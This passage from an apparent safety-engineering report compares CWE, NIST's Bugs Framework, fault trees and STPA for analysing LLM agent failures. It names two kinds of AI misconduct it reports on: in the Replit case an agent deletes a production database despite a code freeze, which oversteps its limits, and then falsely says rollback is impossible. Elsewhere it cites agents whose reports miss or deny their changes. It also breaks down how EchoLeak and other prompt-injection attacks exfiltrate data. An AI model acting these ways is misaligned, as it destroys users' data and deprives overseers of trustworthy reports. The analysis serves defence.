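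MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, an April 2026 collection of 17 weaknesses related to AI products, includes other candidates for the booking failure. One is CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, which MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency". CWE-356 is not in that collection, but MITRE renamed it "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action" in version 5.0, and the new name is a good description of a write that nobody confirms.

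| Part of the booking failure | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops the condition "unpaid" | CWE-1434, unsuitable model settings | Only if the settings caused the mistake |
| An injected instruction reaches the model | CWE-1427, untrusted input in prompts | Good for typed input, less clear for an email |
| No software checks the query | CWE-1426, unchecked AI output | Closest, but a discouraged label |
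| No person confirms the write | CWE-356, missing user interaction | Good, judging by the title |
| The account has rights the task does not need | CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | Does not cover the right to edit bookings |

An account that may edit only bookings would satisfy CWE-250, and the wrong query would still run.

### Missing links

These entries would be more useful if CWE connected them. An attack on the booking agent begins like a chain, because the injected instruction leads to a harmful query, which the next component executes. But the agent must also have write access at the same time, which the injection does not give it. A Requires link records this kind of dependence.

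CWE has no such composite, and neither CWE-1426 nor CWE-1427 appears in MITRE's list of chains. The list's only link for generative AI runs from CWE-1434 (model settings that produce too many wrong outputs) to CWE-684 (software that does not provide its specified function).

MITRE does recognise that the other two entries occur in chains. Both can be primary or resultant, and their examples describe chains. In GCVE's copy of CWE-1427, prompt injection leads to requests that a server should not make (CWE-918) in one product and to code injection (CWE-94) in another. The example in GCVE's copy of CWE-1426 is a chat interface that does not clean up the model's output, which leads to cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where a web page runs code that it should only display. Software that follows the CanPrecede links will miss these connections because they appear only in the text of the entries.

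The gap may close. Version 5.0 allows notes on the links between entries and adds AI-specific phases, such as training, to describe when a weakness arises. It also adds an "Overlaps" link, which MITRE intends for the uncommon case where entries partly overlap. Version 5.0 doesn't add the missing chains, but it lets the people who write them explain them in more detail.

### One label for a GitLab vulnerability

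CVE-2024-3303 shows how much a single label can leave out. It is a flaw in GitLab, a platform where developers store code and discuss problems in tickets called issues. The official record, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), states that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 of its Enterprise Edition.

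CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) has only one label, CWE-1427. The label describes how an attacker could influence the model, but stealing a private issue also requires that the model or one of its tools can read the issue and that its contents can reach a place where the attacker can see them. In MATRA's terms, the label covers the objective "manipulate the model" but not "get the data out".

The downstream flaw could have been an assistant with broader reading rights than it needed, or an unrestricted output channel. Or the assistant may have had suitable rights and the main defect may have been in how GitLab built the prompt, in which case the label would be adequate. The public description is compatible with all three. The record links to GitLab's discussion of the problem, but CIRCL marks that link as requiring permission. GitLab may have had good reasons to restrict access, since details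 that help other developers can also help attackers.

An analyst who wanted to turn this record into a fault tree would have one basic event and a top event, but none of the events between them. Knowing that GitLab patched the product does not supply those events, because the patch could have changed the prompt, the permissions or the output channel. Another company with a similar assistant cannot tell from the record which of the three to inspect.

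Other databases record even less about the weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the weakness type as "Unavailable / Other". A mirror of the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2024-3303*, shows that the database entered a code for insufficient information in August 2025. A researcher counting prompt-injection vulnerabilities would include or miss this one depending on which database they used.

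A good description can help as much as more labels would. The Mattermost record about unrestricted domains has only the discouraged label CWE-1426, but its text describes both the prompt injection and the missing restriction on where the model could send requests. The text therefore shows readers what let the attack succeed, which the label alone doesn't show.

### Cause, operation and consequence

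The Bugs Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, makes the causal links explicit. Irena Bojanova described it in NIST Special Publication 800-231 (2024). Each weakness consists of a cause, an operation and a consequence. The cause is either a bug, which is a defect in the operation, or a fault, which is something wrong with the data or other material it works on. The consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next, until the chain reaches a final error that an attacker can exploit.

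In simplified wording, the image program's failure looks like this:

| Cause | Operation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not allow for very large totals | Calculate the size | The size is too small |
| The size is too small | Reserve memory | The memory block is too small |
| The memory block is too small | Store the images | The program writes outside the block |

CWE-680 describes the same failure with two weaknesses. The longer version also includes the step between them, in which the program reserves too little memory. Each consequence has to match the next cause, so an analyst who leaves out a step will notice the gap. The first row identifies the bug, and fixing it prevents all the steps in the rows below.

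The framework also distinguishes validating the form of data from verifying its meaning. This distinction fits the booking query, which was valid SQL with the wrong meaning. CWE-1426 uses "validation" for both.

The first row is difficult to fill in because a chain in the Bugs Framework normally starts with a bug that somebody can fix, and it is usually impossible to determine why a model dropped a condition on one occasion. An analyst could start the chain later, with the missing verification as the bug and the model's query as faulty data from outside. That would clearly describe the platform's part in the failure, but it would treat the model like any other source of bad input.

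The framework's published classes cover areas such as input checks, data types and memory, but not trained models. It is reasonable to expect the framework to be useful for failures that pass through a language model, but there appears to be no published example of this use.

### Catalogues of attacks and risks

ATLAS, another MITRE catalogue, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications lists the risks its contributors consider most important, such as prompt injection and excessive agency. Neither catalogue records how one software defect leads to another.

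Sources put "prompt injection" in different categories. ATLAS lists it as a technique and OWASP lists it as a risk, while GCVE's copy of CWE-1427 calls it an "attack-oriented term" for changing prompts, whether through this weakness or others. MITRE acknowledges that in version 4.20 of CWE, common attacks on AI were still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible. It attributes this partly to research that has concentrated on attacks.

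ATLAS also includes case studies that list an attacker's techniques in order. These sequences are useful for attack trees, and Van hamme and colleagues use catalogues like ATLAS to find branches. But the sequences don't show which defects allowed each technique to work. For example, indirect prompt injection may succeed because of excessive rights in one product and an unrestricted output channel in another.

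The catalogues still have few links between them. MITRE's D3FEND links weaknesses to offensive and defensive techniques, but its page for CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, lists neither. An analyst who starts from that weakness therefore has to find the relevant attacks and defences elsewhere.

### How often unchecked output reaches a sensitive function

Public records depend on somebody finding a flaw, reporting it and choosing a label. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead searched source code using taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program. If the data reaches a sensitive function, called a sink, without an adequate check, the program has a potential vulnerability.

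Taint analysis normally starts from user input, but He et al. started from language model output. They collected interfaces to 49 model providers and 48 intermediary libraries, and used a language model to identify the wrappers developers had written around them. The sinks were 236 functions that run commands, change files, query databases or do similar work.

A language model then removed likely false alarms. It discarded cases where the prompt was fixed in the code, since a user could not influence the prompt, and cases where the program adequately checked the output before using it. Deciding whether a check is adequate requires judgement. For example, a filter that looks for two suspicious phrases may not be adequate.

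On a test set of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, or 77%. Two earlier tools, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, found 17 and 7. They found fewer partly because they need to run an application and often could not set up a working environment for it, while TaintP2X only reads the code.

He and colleagues then analysed 4,772 open-source GitHub repositories. The tool reported 101 paths from model output to a sensitive function, in 75 projects.

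| Sensitive function | Paths |
|---|---|
| Running code or commands | 74 |
| Reading or writing arbitrary files | 15 |
| Sending requests from the server | 9 |
| Sending email | 2 |
| Querying a database with SQL | 1 |

Developers had confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities and fixed five by the time of publication. The tool's precision is high according to He and colleagues, but the confirmations establish only that about 7% of the 101 reported paths are real. The true share may be much higher, because developers may not have assessed some of the unconfirmed paths.

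The 75 projects are about 1.6% of the repositories. The share with such a flaw could be considerably larger among programs that let a model act, because a program whose model only writes text for a person has no dangerous path to find. The tool also missed 8 of the 35 vulnerabilities in the test set, and it may miss others in real projects.

A reported path is only part of a compound failure. The code shows that a model's output can reach a database, but the damage a bad query can do also depends on the database account's permissions, which are often set outside that code. The threat model concerns malicious users and planted text, so the results do not measure how often an honest mistake passes through the same path.

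He and colleagues say CWE-1426 describes the pattern they studied. Under MITRE's advice, however, most of their findings should be labelled as code or command injection, and the file and network findings should get other labels. Following that advice would spread the results across several catalogue entries, even though they needed one name for a single pattern.

### Counting records

A shared vocabulary still has advantages over each team's own terms. Developers can search for a weakness by number, compare products and find mitigations that others have already written down. In November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 vulnerabilities labelled CWE-1427, a count it could not have made if every supplier had described the problem in its own words.

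The number is hard to interpret because it depends on how suppliers choose labels and includes vulnerabilities with very different consequences. One of the 29 lets a user make an assistant reveal its hidden instructions, while others involve access to data or tools. A rise in the count could mean more flaws, more people looking for them or better labelling. The count also can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many products or requests to divide it by.

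Changes to the catalogue make comparisons over time harder. Version 5.0 deprecated three weaknesses, including one still required by MITRE's composite for cross-site request forgery, an attack that makes a user's browser send unwanted requests. MITRE also expects to revise CWE-1426, after which older records with that label may no longer match the definition.

A CVE record also concerns a named product, while a compound failure can involve several. In the booking case, one project supplied the agent, another organisation supplied the model, and the developer created the database account and turned off confirmation. Each product may have worked as documented. The dangerous combination existed only on that developer's platform, so it would probably never receive a CVE record or be included in the public count.

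The model's mistake is the hardest part to record. CWE could in principle cover it, since MITRE writes that most weaknesses concern potentially insecure behaviour, whether this comes from design, code, configuration or data-driven behaviour such as that of AI. But the AI entries describe defects in how a product uses a model: it builds prompts badly, fails to check output, or fails to handle manipulated images and sounds.

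CWE-1434 is the closest entry. It covers settings that produce "an unacceptably high rate" of wrong or unexpected outputs. The definition gives no threshold, so an analyst would have to measure the rate and decide what is acceptable. The entry also applies only when the settings are at fault. If the booking agent drops a condition in 1 of 500 requests under sensible settings, an analyst can use CWE to describe the software that accepted the query, but CWE has no entry for the agent's mistake.

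## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

CWE has no entry for the booking agent's dropped condition, but an STPA analyst would call the resulting query an unsafe control action, meaning a command that leads to a hazard in the context where a controller gives it. The standard guide to STPA is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the method's underlying theory of accidents, in which a system can cause harm even when all its parts work.

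### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers usually handle a complex system by dividing it into parts, studying each part separately and combining the results. Leveson argues that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if no feedback loops or other indirect influences connect them. Most older electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough. Systems that rely heavily on software often don't, and the danger can then lie in how the parts interact.

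Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The devices and the ferries all worked properly, but the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

The Mars Polar Lander is a more expensive example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. As expected, the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and turned the engines off 40 metres above the surface.

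Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A program, a person or a regulation has to keep the system within safe limits, and an accident means that this control was inadequate. Preventing component failures is only part of the task.

A fault tree can represent both accidents once somebody knows how they happened. Finding such a cause beforehand is harder, because an analyst who checks how each part could break has no reason to suspect a working anti-theft device. The booking failure is a mixed case, since the model made a mistake but the database and the payment program worked as intended.

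### The four steps

The analyst starts by listing losses and hazards. A loss affects something that stakeholders value, such as a customer's paid reservation. A hazard is a system state that designers can control and that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city is not. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, without naming components, because naming a cause this early makes it easy to overlook others.

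One hazard for the booking platform is that the database lists a valid paid booking as cancelled. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that a paid booking must keep its status unless someone with the right to cancel it has requested the cancellation.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up.

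```
Developer
   │  requests          ▲  reports of what the agent did
   ▼                    │
Agent
   │  queries           ▲  results and error messages
   ▼                    │
Booking database
```

Each controller has a control algorithm, which determines what it does, and a process model, which contains its assumptions about the thing it controls. An arrow in the diagram means that a controller can send a command, but the receiver may not follow it. This makes the diagram suitable for language models, since a developer can instruct a model but cannot rely on it to comply.

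The third step is to list the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. These circumstances fall into four types. The handbook's main example is an automatic brake controller on an aircraft, and the same types apply to the booking agent.

| How the command is unsafe | Brake controller | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not brake after landing | It leaves old unpaid bookings in place when asked to cancel them |
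| Given | It brakes during a normal take-off | It sends an update that covers paid bookings |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It brakes too late after touchdown | It cancels a booking while the payment is going through |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed down enough | Does not apply to a single query |

The circumstances are essential to identifying an unsafe control action, because braking is necessary on landing but dangerous at take-off. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but the types are so broad that an analyst can consider all four and still miss a circumstance that matters.

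An unsafe command stays in the table even if a safeguard would normally catch it. For example, adding a human reviewer to the booking platform would not remove the faulty update, because the designers would still not want the agent to send it.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a component might not carry out a safe one. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the aircraft has landed but the controller does not brake, because its process model still represents the aircraft as airborne. The wheels are sliding on a wet runway instead of turning, so the wheel speed is too low to indicate a landing. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes such as "sensor failure", since a list hides how causes combine.

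For the booking agent, the scenarios include a dropped condition, an ambiguous request and an injected instruction. The analyst also has to examine the feedback. Before the query runs, neither the agent nor the developer receives any sign that it covers paid bookings, and a report afterwards comes too late to stop the notices and refunds. A preview that counts the affected bookings by payment status would provide this feedback in time.

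The fault tree represented the reviewer as one event. An STPA analyst would also ask what the reviewer sees. Finding a missing condition in a line of SQL is harder than reading that most of the bookings about to be cancelled are paid.

### A calendar agent that reveals too much

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to agents, using a calendar assistant as their example. The assistant resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to the calendar. It has one tool that lists all events with their details, one that changes an event and one that sends an email.

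A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent suggests moving the meeting, the user agrees, and the notification email discloses details of the appointment to colleagues. There is no attacker, and the tools work as their developers intended, but private text that came in through one tool goes out through another.

Doshi and colleagues first identify the people the agent affects and what those people value. They define a loss for each value, look for behaviour that could cause it, and decide which losses are important enough to address. They then derive requirements from these losses in ordinary language, followed by rules that software can enforce.

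| Stage | Privacy | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | Other people at the event |
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about each change |
| Rule | Event details are private to non-attendees, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient | One email to every attendee directly follows each call that changes an event |

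A model may read the requirements and still break them, so Doshi and colleagues want separate software to check every tool call before it runs. The software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and ask the user about the rest. This would reduce the number of confirmation requests, which people get used to approving when they receive too many.

The software can apply these rules only if the private data has been identified. Doshi and colleagues propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The labels would indicate what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. The software can ask the user about data labelled "unsure", but it won't stop the email if a medical appointment is wrongly labelled as public.

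The two rules can also conflict. The agent has to read the calendar to find a free time, so its choice of 3 pm depends partly on the medical appointment. Under a strict reading of the privacy rule, the new meeting time would also be private, and the agent could not send Bob the notice that the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that blocks every email after the agent has listed events, which would also block the notice to Bob. They suggest a more flexible policy that hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

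### What the Alloy check covers

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that checks logical models of software. Their model describes the agent's steps, its tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. Alloy searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data in an email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still carry out useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

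Such a search is stronger than testing a sample of requests because it checks every sequence within its bounds. But Doshi and colleagues do not state how long the sequences were, and a leak that needs a longer one could remain. The result also depends on correct labels and on software that intercepts every call, which they had not yet built when they published the paper in January 2026.

The five-page paper also shortens STPA, going from losses to dangerous behaviour and then straight to requirements. It omits the control structure, the table of unsafe control actions and the separate set of loss scenarios. Filling in the table for the email command shows what these steps could add.

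| Email command | Example | Covered by a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An attendee does not hear about the new time | Yes |
| Given | Bob receives details of the medical appointment | Yes |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent announces a new time that the calendar then rejects | No |

As worded, the notification rule applies to every call to change an event, even if the change fails, so the agent would announce a move that never took place. The rule should apply only to changes the calendar accepted. In the fourth step of a full analysis, the analyst looks for commands that a component receives but does not carry out, and would have a good chance of noticing this problem.

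### People who control the model

Before working on the calendar agent, Hong and Kästner helped analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails, in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025). The assistant runs inside ChatGPT and gets its information from the AllTrails website through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another.

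They used the language model GPT-4o to help identify 20 stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of them, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

Fifty is still far more than the handbook's seven to ten. Some entries describe missing safeguards, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system, rather than dangerous states. A long list like this is useful for brainstorming, but it gives the later steps a less precise starting point.

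Hong and colleagues designed controls for three of the hazards and drew the resulting control structure. They then examined one control action in detail, data scientists changing the language model or its prompt. The change is unsafe if they switch to a new version before analysing it thoroughly, perhaps because they trust its improvements and do not check how it works with the API. It is also unsafe if they make it too late, for example because they have too much data to notice a problem. Yang's tests, in which a newer Claude model missed more dangerous actions than an older one, show why an upgrade needs care.

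The analysis also showed that nothing ensured anyone would look at the monitoring dashboard, one of their planned controls. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. They did not publish a similar analysis of the model's own API calls, which is the part most relevant to compound failures.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three earlier kinds of AI system: one that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses, and one that generates images for artists' storyboards. The paper includes three control diagrams for each system, covering stages such as data collection, model development and use.

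The study found three types of unsafe control action. Some were malfunctions, such as a false sepsis alarm. Others were poor design choices or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for a safety filter. The rest came from poor communication, such as giving developers the wrong safety requirements. Missing feedback between teams was a common cause, because developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier. The study is evidence that STPA can include the people around a model, but it is weaker evidence that STPA works for tool calls, because none of the three systems was an agent that uses a language model to call tools.

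### Feedback that never arrives

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Google's published examples concern ordinary software, but the same problems can affect an agent.

In a December 2024 article published by USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe an outage from 2021. A program called the quota rightsizer reduced a service's reserved resources if the service consistently used less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was too low and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not send anyone a notification about the pending change. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

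The quota calculation was correct for the figure it received. Google's engineers had paid close attention to that calculation and less to the feedback it depended on, and they have since found the same pattern in other systems. The case also shows why STPA distinguishes a hazard from a loss. The system was in a dangerous state for weeks, so there was plenty of time to act if anyone had known.

Google tells this story after the outage, so it is weak evidence that STPA can predict failures. Klein and colleagues describe a flaw that engineers found before it caused an incident. Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from an outside source. A program compares each new list with the previous one and sends Maps only the differences. If a command to add a closure has no effect, the closure appears on both lists at the next comparison, so the program finds no difference and never resends the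 command. The map keeps showing the road as open.

"No component failed," according to Klein and colleagues, because every part did what its design required. An analyst could still call the one lost command a fault. The design flaw is that the program assumes Maps matches the last list it processed, so a brief problem becomes permanent. Feedback about which closures Maps actually shows would correct this. Klein and colleagues estimate that dealing with the flaws takes 26 engineer-hours at the design stage, compared with months if they are left until later.

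An agent that sends a command and assumes it worked has the same flaw. If the database rejects a cancellation, such an agent may report success to the developer and move on to the next task.

### Retrieval systems and deliberate attacks

Analysts working for the US Department of Defense have used STPA to decide what to test in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer questions by finding relevant passages in a collection of documents and adding them to the model's prompt. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) combined STPA with published work on AI risks, reduced the results to six scenarios, and rated each one for a fictional business-intelligence tool.

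| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects a poor answer | High | High |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| Users rely on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| A user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High |
| Someone uses the system without authorisation | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |

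The fixed set of scenarios saves time, because even experts found it very difficult to produce a complete enough list of hazards from scratch. But Charnetzki and Pomales assume that a person reads the output and decides what to do. In the booking case, the database executes the output before anyone reads it, so an analyst would have to add scenarios in which software acts on a bad output immediately.

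STPA can also cover deliberate attacks. In the handbook's version, the analyst also asks how an adversary could cause each scenario. A variant called STPA-Sec follows the same four steps but looks for attacks that would lead to unsafe control actions. Its users assume that accidents and attacks result from the same design flaws, so one remedy may prevent both. A preview of the affected bookings, for example, could expose a harmful update whether the model wrote it by mistake or because of an injected instruction.

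*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a trial of the method in a wargame at the Software Engineering Institute. The system was a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervised through an AI agent. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of the method.

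The teams identified the same four losses but ranked them differently. They also identified most of the same hazards, though the defenders missed one, a drone becoming uncontrollable. The attackers then proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks, but the defenders in this exercise anticipated fewer than half. No team used a different method, so the exercise cannot show whether another would have done better or worse. For at least one attack, the teams needed a practical test to tell whether the planned protection would work. The clearer benefit was that the method directed the attackers to the whole system instead of the AI component alone.

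### Worst cases without probabilities

An STPA analysis of the booking platform would identify the faulty update but would not give a probability like the fault tree's 65% chance of an incident per year. Leveson and Thomas defend leaving out probabilities. They call STPA a worst-case method and argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before there is a detailed design, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. On real projects, they have seen teams dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even though there were plausible ways for them to occur.

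They also criticise numerical targets in aviation, such as fewer than 5 cases of a certain braking fault in a billion flights, because engineers cannot ensure that software meets them. That argument is strong for very rare failures but weaker for an error rate like the booking model's 1 in 500, which a team can measure with a few thousand tests.

To decide which scenarios to address first, the handbook suggests ranking them by the losses they could cause. A weekly mistake and an almost impossible one would then rank equally if both cancelled paid bookings. Charnetzki and Pomales add a rating for technical risk, and Klein and colleagues compare the effort and impact of each remedy. These additions help set priorities, but they do not show whether a reviewer who misses 1 wrong query in 4 is good enough.

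### Dependence on the drawing

The results also depend on how the analyst draws the control structure. In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues treat the software's alarm as a command if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, and as feedback if doctors can decide for themselves. They also acknowledge that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and that a diagram of commands and feedback describes collaboration and social influence poorly.

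Leveson and Thomas reply that such mistakes usually have little effect. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, the command will not appear in the table of unsafe control actions. But the analyst considers missing and delayed feedback in the fourth step, and should find the same scenario there.

This reply does not cover a connection missing from the drawing. If the analyst forgets that the booking agent has a browser, there is no arrow to examine in either step. A second team drawing the system independently could help, as it did when the attackers in the drone exercise found a hazard that the defenders had missed. For an agent, the analyst can also check the drawing against the list of tools in the agent's configuration.

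### Time and expertise

Hong and colleagues found that an analysis with more than a thousand hazards quickly becomes unmanageable without technical support. Training was also difficult at Google. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that participants in a two-day workshop struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. Only about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop on the whole method attended, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems.

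An analysis can start small. The handbook's minimum is one controller, one command and one controlled process. Control structures at Google typically have 10 to 15 boxes, but Holthaus describes one with only four in which the team immediately noticed missing feedback. Google's engineers report in the USENIX article that an analysis takes them some engineer-weeks and that they have found hundreds of scenarios before these led to an outage, but they do not say how many outages this prevented. According to the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

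Language models can do some of the work, as the hiking-trail study showed, but people still have to direct it. In the University of York study *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out analyses on their own, using STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which also analyses a system as a whole. ChatGPT generally did better, but both failed to apply systems thinking or to build on their answers to earlier prompts. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious weakness when using STPA, because every step uses the results of the one before. Newer models may do better, but the study is a reason to check their work at each step.

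### Causes inside the model

STPA is less helpful for explaining why a language model makes a mistake. Engineers can inspect a brake controller's decision rules and the variable that records whether the aircraft has landed, but a language model has no separate, readable part for its control algorithm or process model. Rismani and colleagues had a related problem drawing a useful boundary around the model in their diagrams, because developers choose its training data and architecture but do not control what it learns and sometimes do not understand it. A fault tree that breaks the model into its internal components, like the one by Pitale and colleagues, is more helpful for analyzing faults in those components.

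Developers can often prevent the harm without knowing the internal cause. Hong and colleagues treat the language model as an unreliable component and put controls around it. Likewise, the calendar agent's privacy rule applies no matter why the model included the appointment in the email.

An analyst may never learn why the booking agent's model left out "unpaid", but the developer could replace free-form SQL with a cancellation tool that rejects any call without a payment status. The model could then no longer omit the condition, though it could still enter the wrong status.

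## Testing the methods against failures that happened

The booking failure is invented, so its only causes are the ones Van hamme and colleagues gave it. Records of real failures have gaps, and people disagree about the causes. The three public cases below are an attack, an accident, and a set of tests in which a configuration mistake combined with bad judgement by the models.

All the analyses below rely on hindsight. Anyone who knows what went wrong can choose the right top event and draw the right branches. The cases therefore show what each method can express, but not that an analyst would have foreseen the failure.

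A test of these methods should include both attacks and accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 reported agent incidents by root cause. Untrusted instructions, which cause prompt injection, account for 82 incidents (41%), but the next three most common causes involve no injected instructions. The researchers assigned causes from summaries of the reports, and one of them later read 30 incidents and agreed with every label. People do not report every incident, so the shares may not hold for agents in general.

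### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and documents. In the CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft writes only that AI command injection allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Aim Security discovered the flaw. Microsoft fixed it in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

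That paper describes EchoLeak as a combination of four conditions, which fit under a single AND gate:

```
Confidential content reaches an outside attacker
AND
├─ Copilot retrieves an email that the attacker sent
├─ The model follows an instruction in that email
├─ Copilot can read confidential content
└─ Copilot's output can trigger a request to an outside address
```

The model flaw was following an instruction from a stranger's email. The downstream flaw was the open path to an outside address, which was dangerous because Copilot could also read so much. The missing check would have compared what an output contained with where it was going. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the software around the model stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but that its design is not public.

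The tree has one minimal cut set with four events, so removing any of them would prevent the leak. The assistant would be of little use without two of them, reading emails and reading internal documents. Engineers can make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but only closing the outside path removes an event completely.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a similar strategy without naming EchoLeak. Microsoft does not rely on blocking every injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, for example by blocking a known way of sending data out.

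An attack tree would contain the same four conditions, but the analyst would also have to list every other route by which data could leave. The fault tree above groups those routes into a single event. Neither tree can give the probability that the model complies. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden command from a user's request, or may have identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out which happened, investigators would need activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

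EchoLeak's CVE record has one label, CWE-74, the general entry for injection. That label covers the unsafe handling of output but not Copilot's reading rights. Anyone counting records with the newer prompt-injection label would miss EchoLeak. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, partly because they disagree about whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component.

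In STPA, the unsafe control action is Copilot sending out a request that contains confidential content while it answers a user. The analyst would then ask who could have stopped it. The attack needed no action by the user, so the user had no chance to refuse. Microsoft uses explicit consent where other defences are not enough, for example by having Copilot draft an email that only the user can send. STPA would not show how much skill the attack required or how often anyone would attempt it.

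### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025).

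Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. The application was a demo but held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The two model flaws are the deletion and the false statement about recovery. The downstream flaw is that an agent doing development work could change production data. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which is about reconstructing AI-related losses, also treats this access as the decisive issue. The missing check is software that enforces the freeze. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model.

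| Method | Would record | Would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Deletion requires both the agent's command and its access; permanent loss also requires that recovery fails | The false statement, if the top event is the deletion |
| Attack tree | The same two requirements, with an accident as the threat source | The reason the agent broke the freeze, since no attacker chose the route |
| CWE | Unnecessary privileges | Both model flaws |
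| STPA | A delete command during a freeze, and false feedback to the developer | How often agents break a freeze |

STPA has an advantage with the false statement, which destroyed no data but could have stopped Lemkin from restoring it. In STPA terms, the developer controls recovery and needs accurate feedback to start it.

Kaya and colleagues found that agents are an unreliable source of such feedback. In at least a fifth of the trials that did damage, their small models gave no usable report of what they had done, usually because they reached the turn limit first. At least 4% of the reports the agents wrote missed or denied the change. A developer should therefore get the state of the data from the database and its logs, as *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* also recommends.

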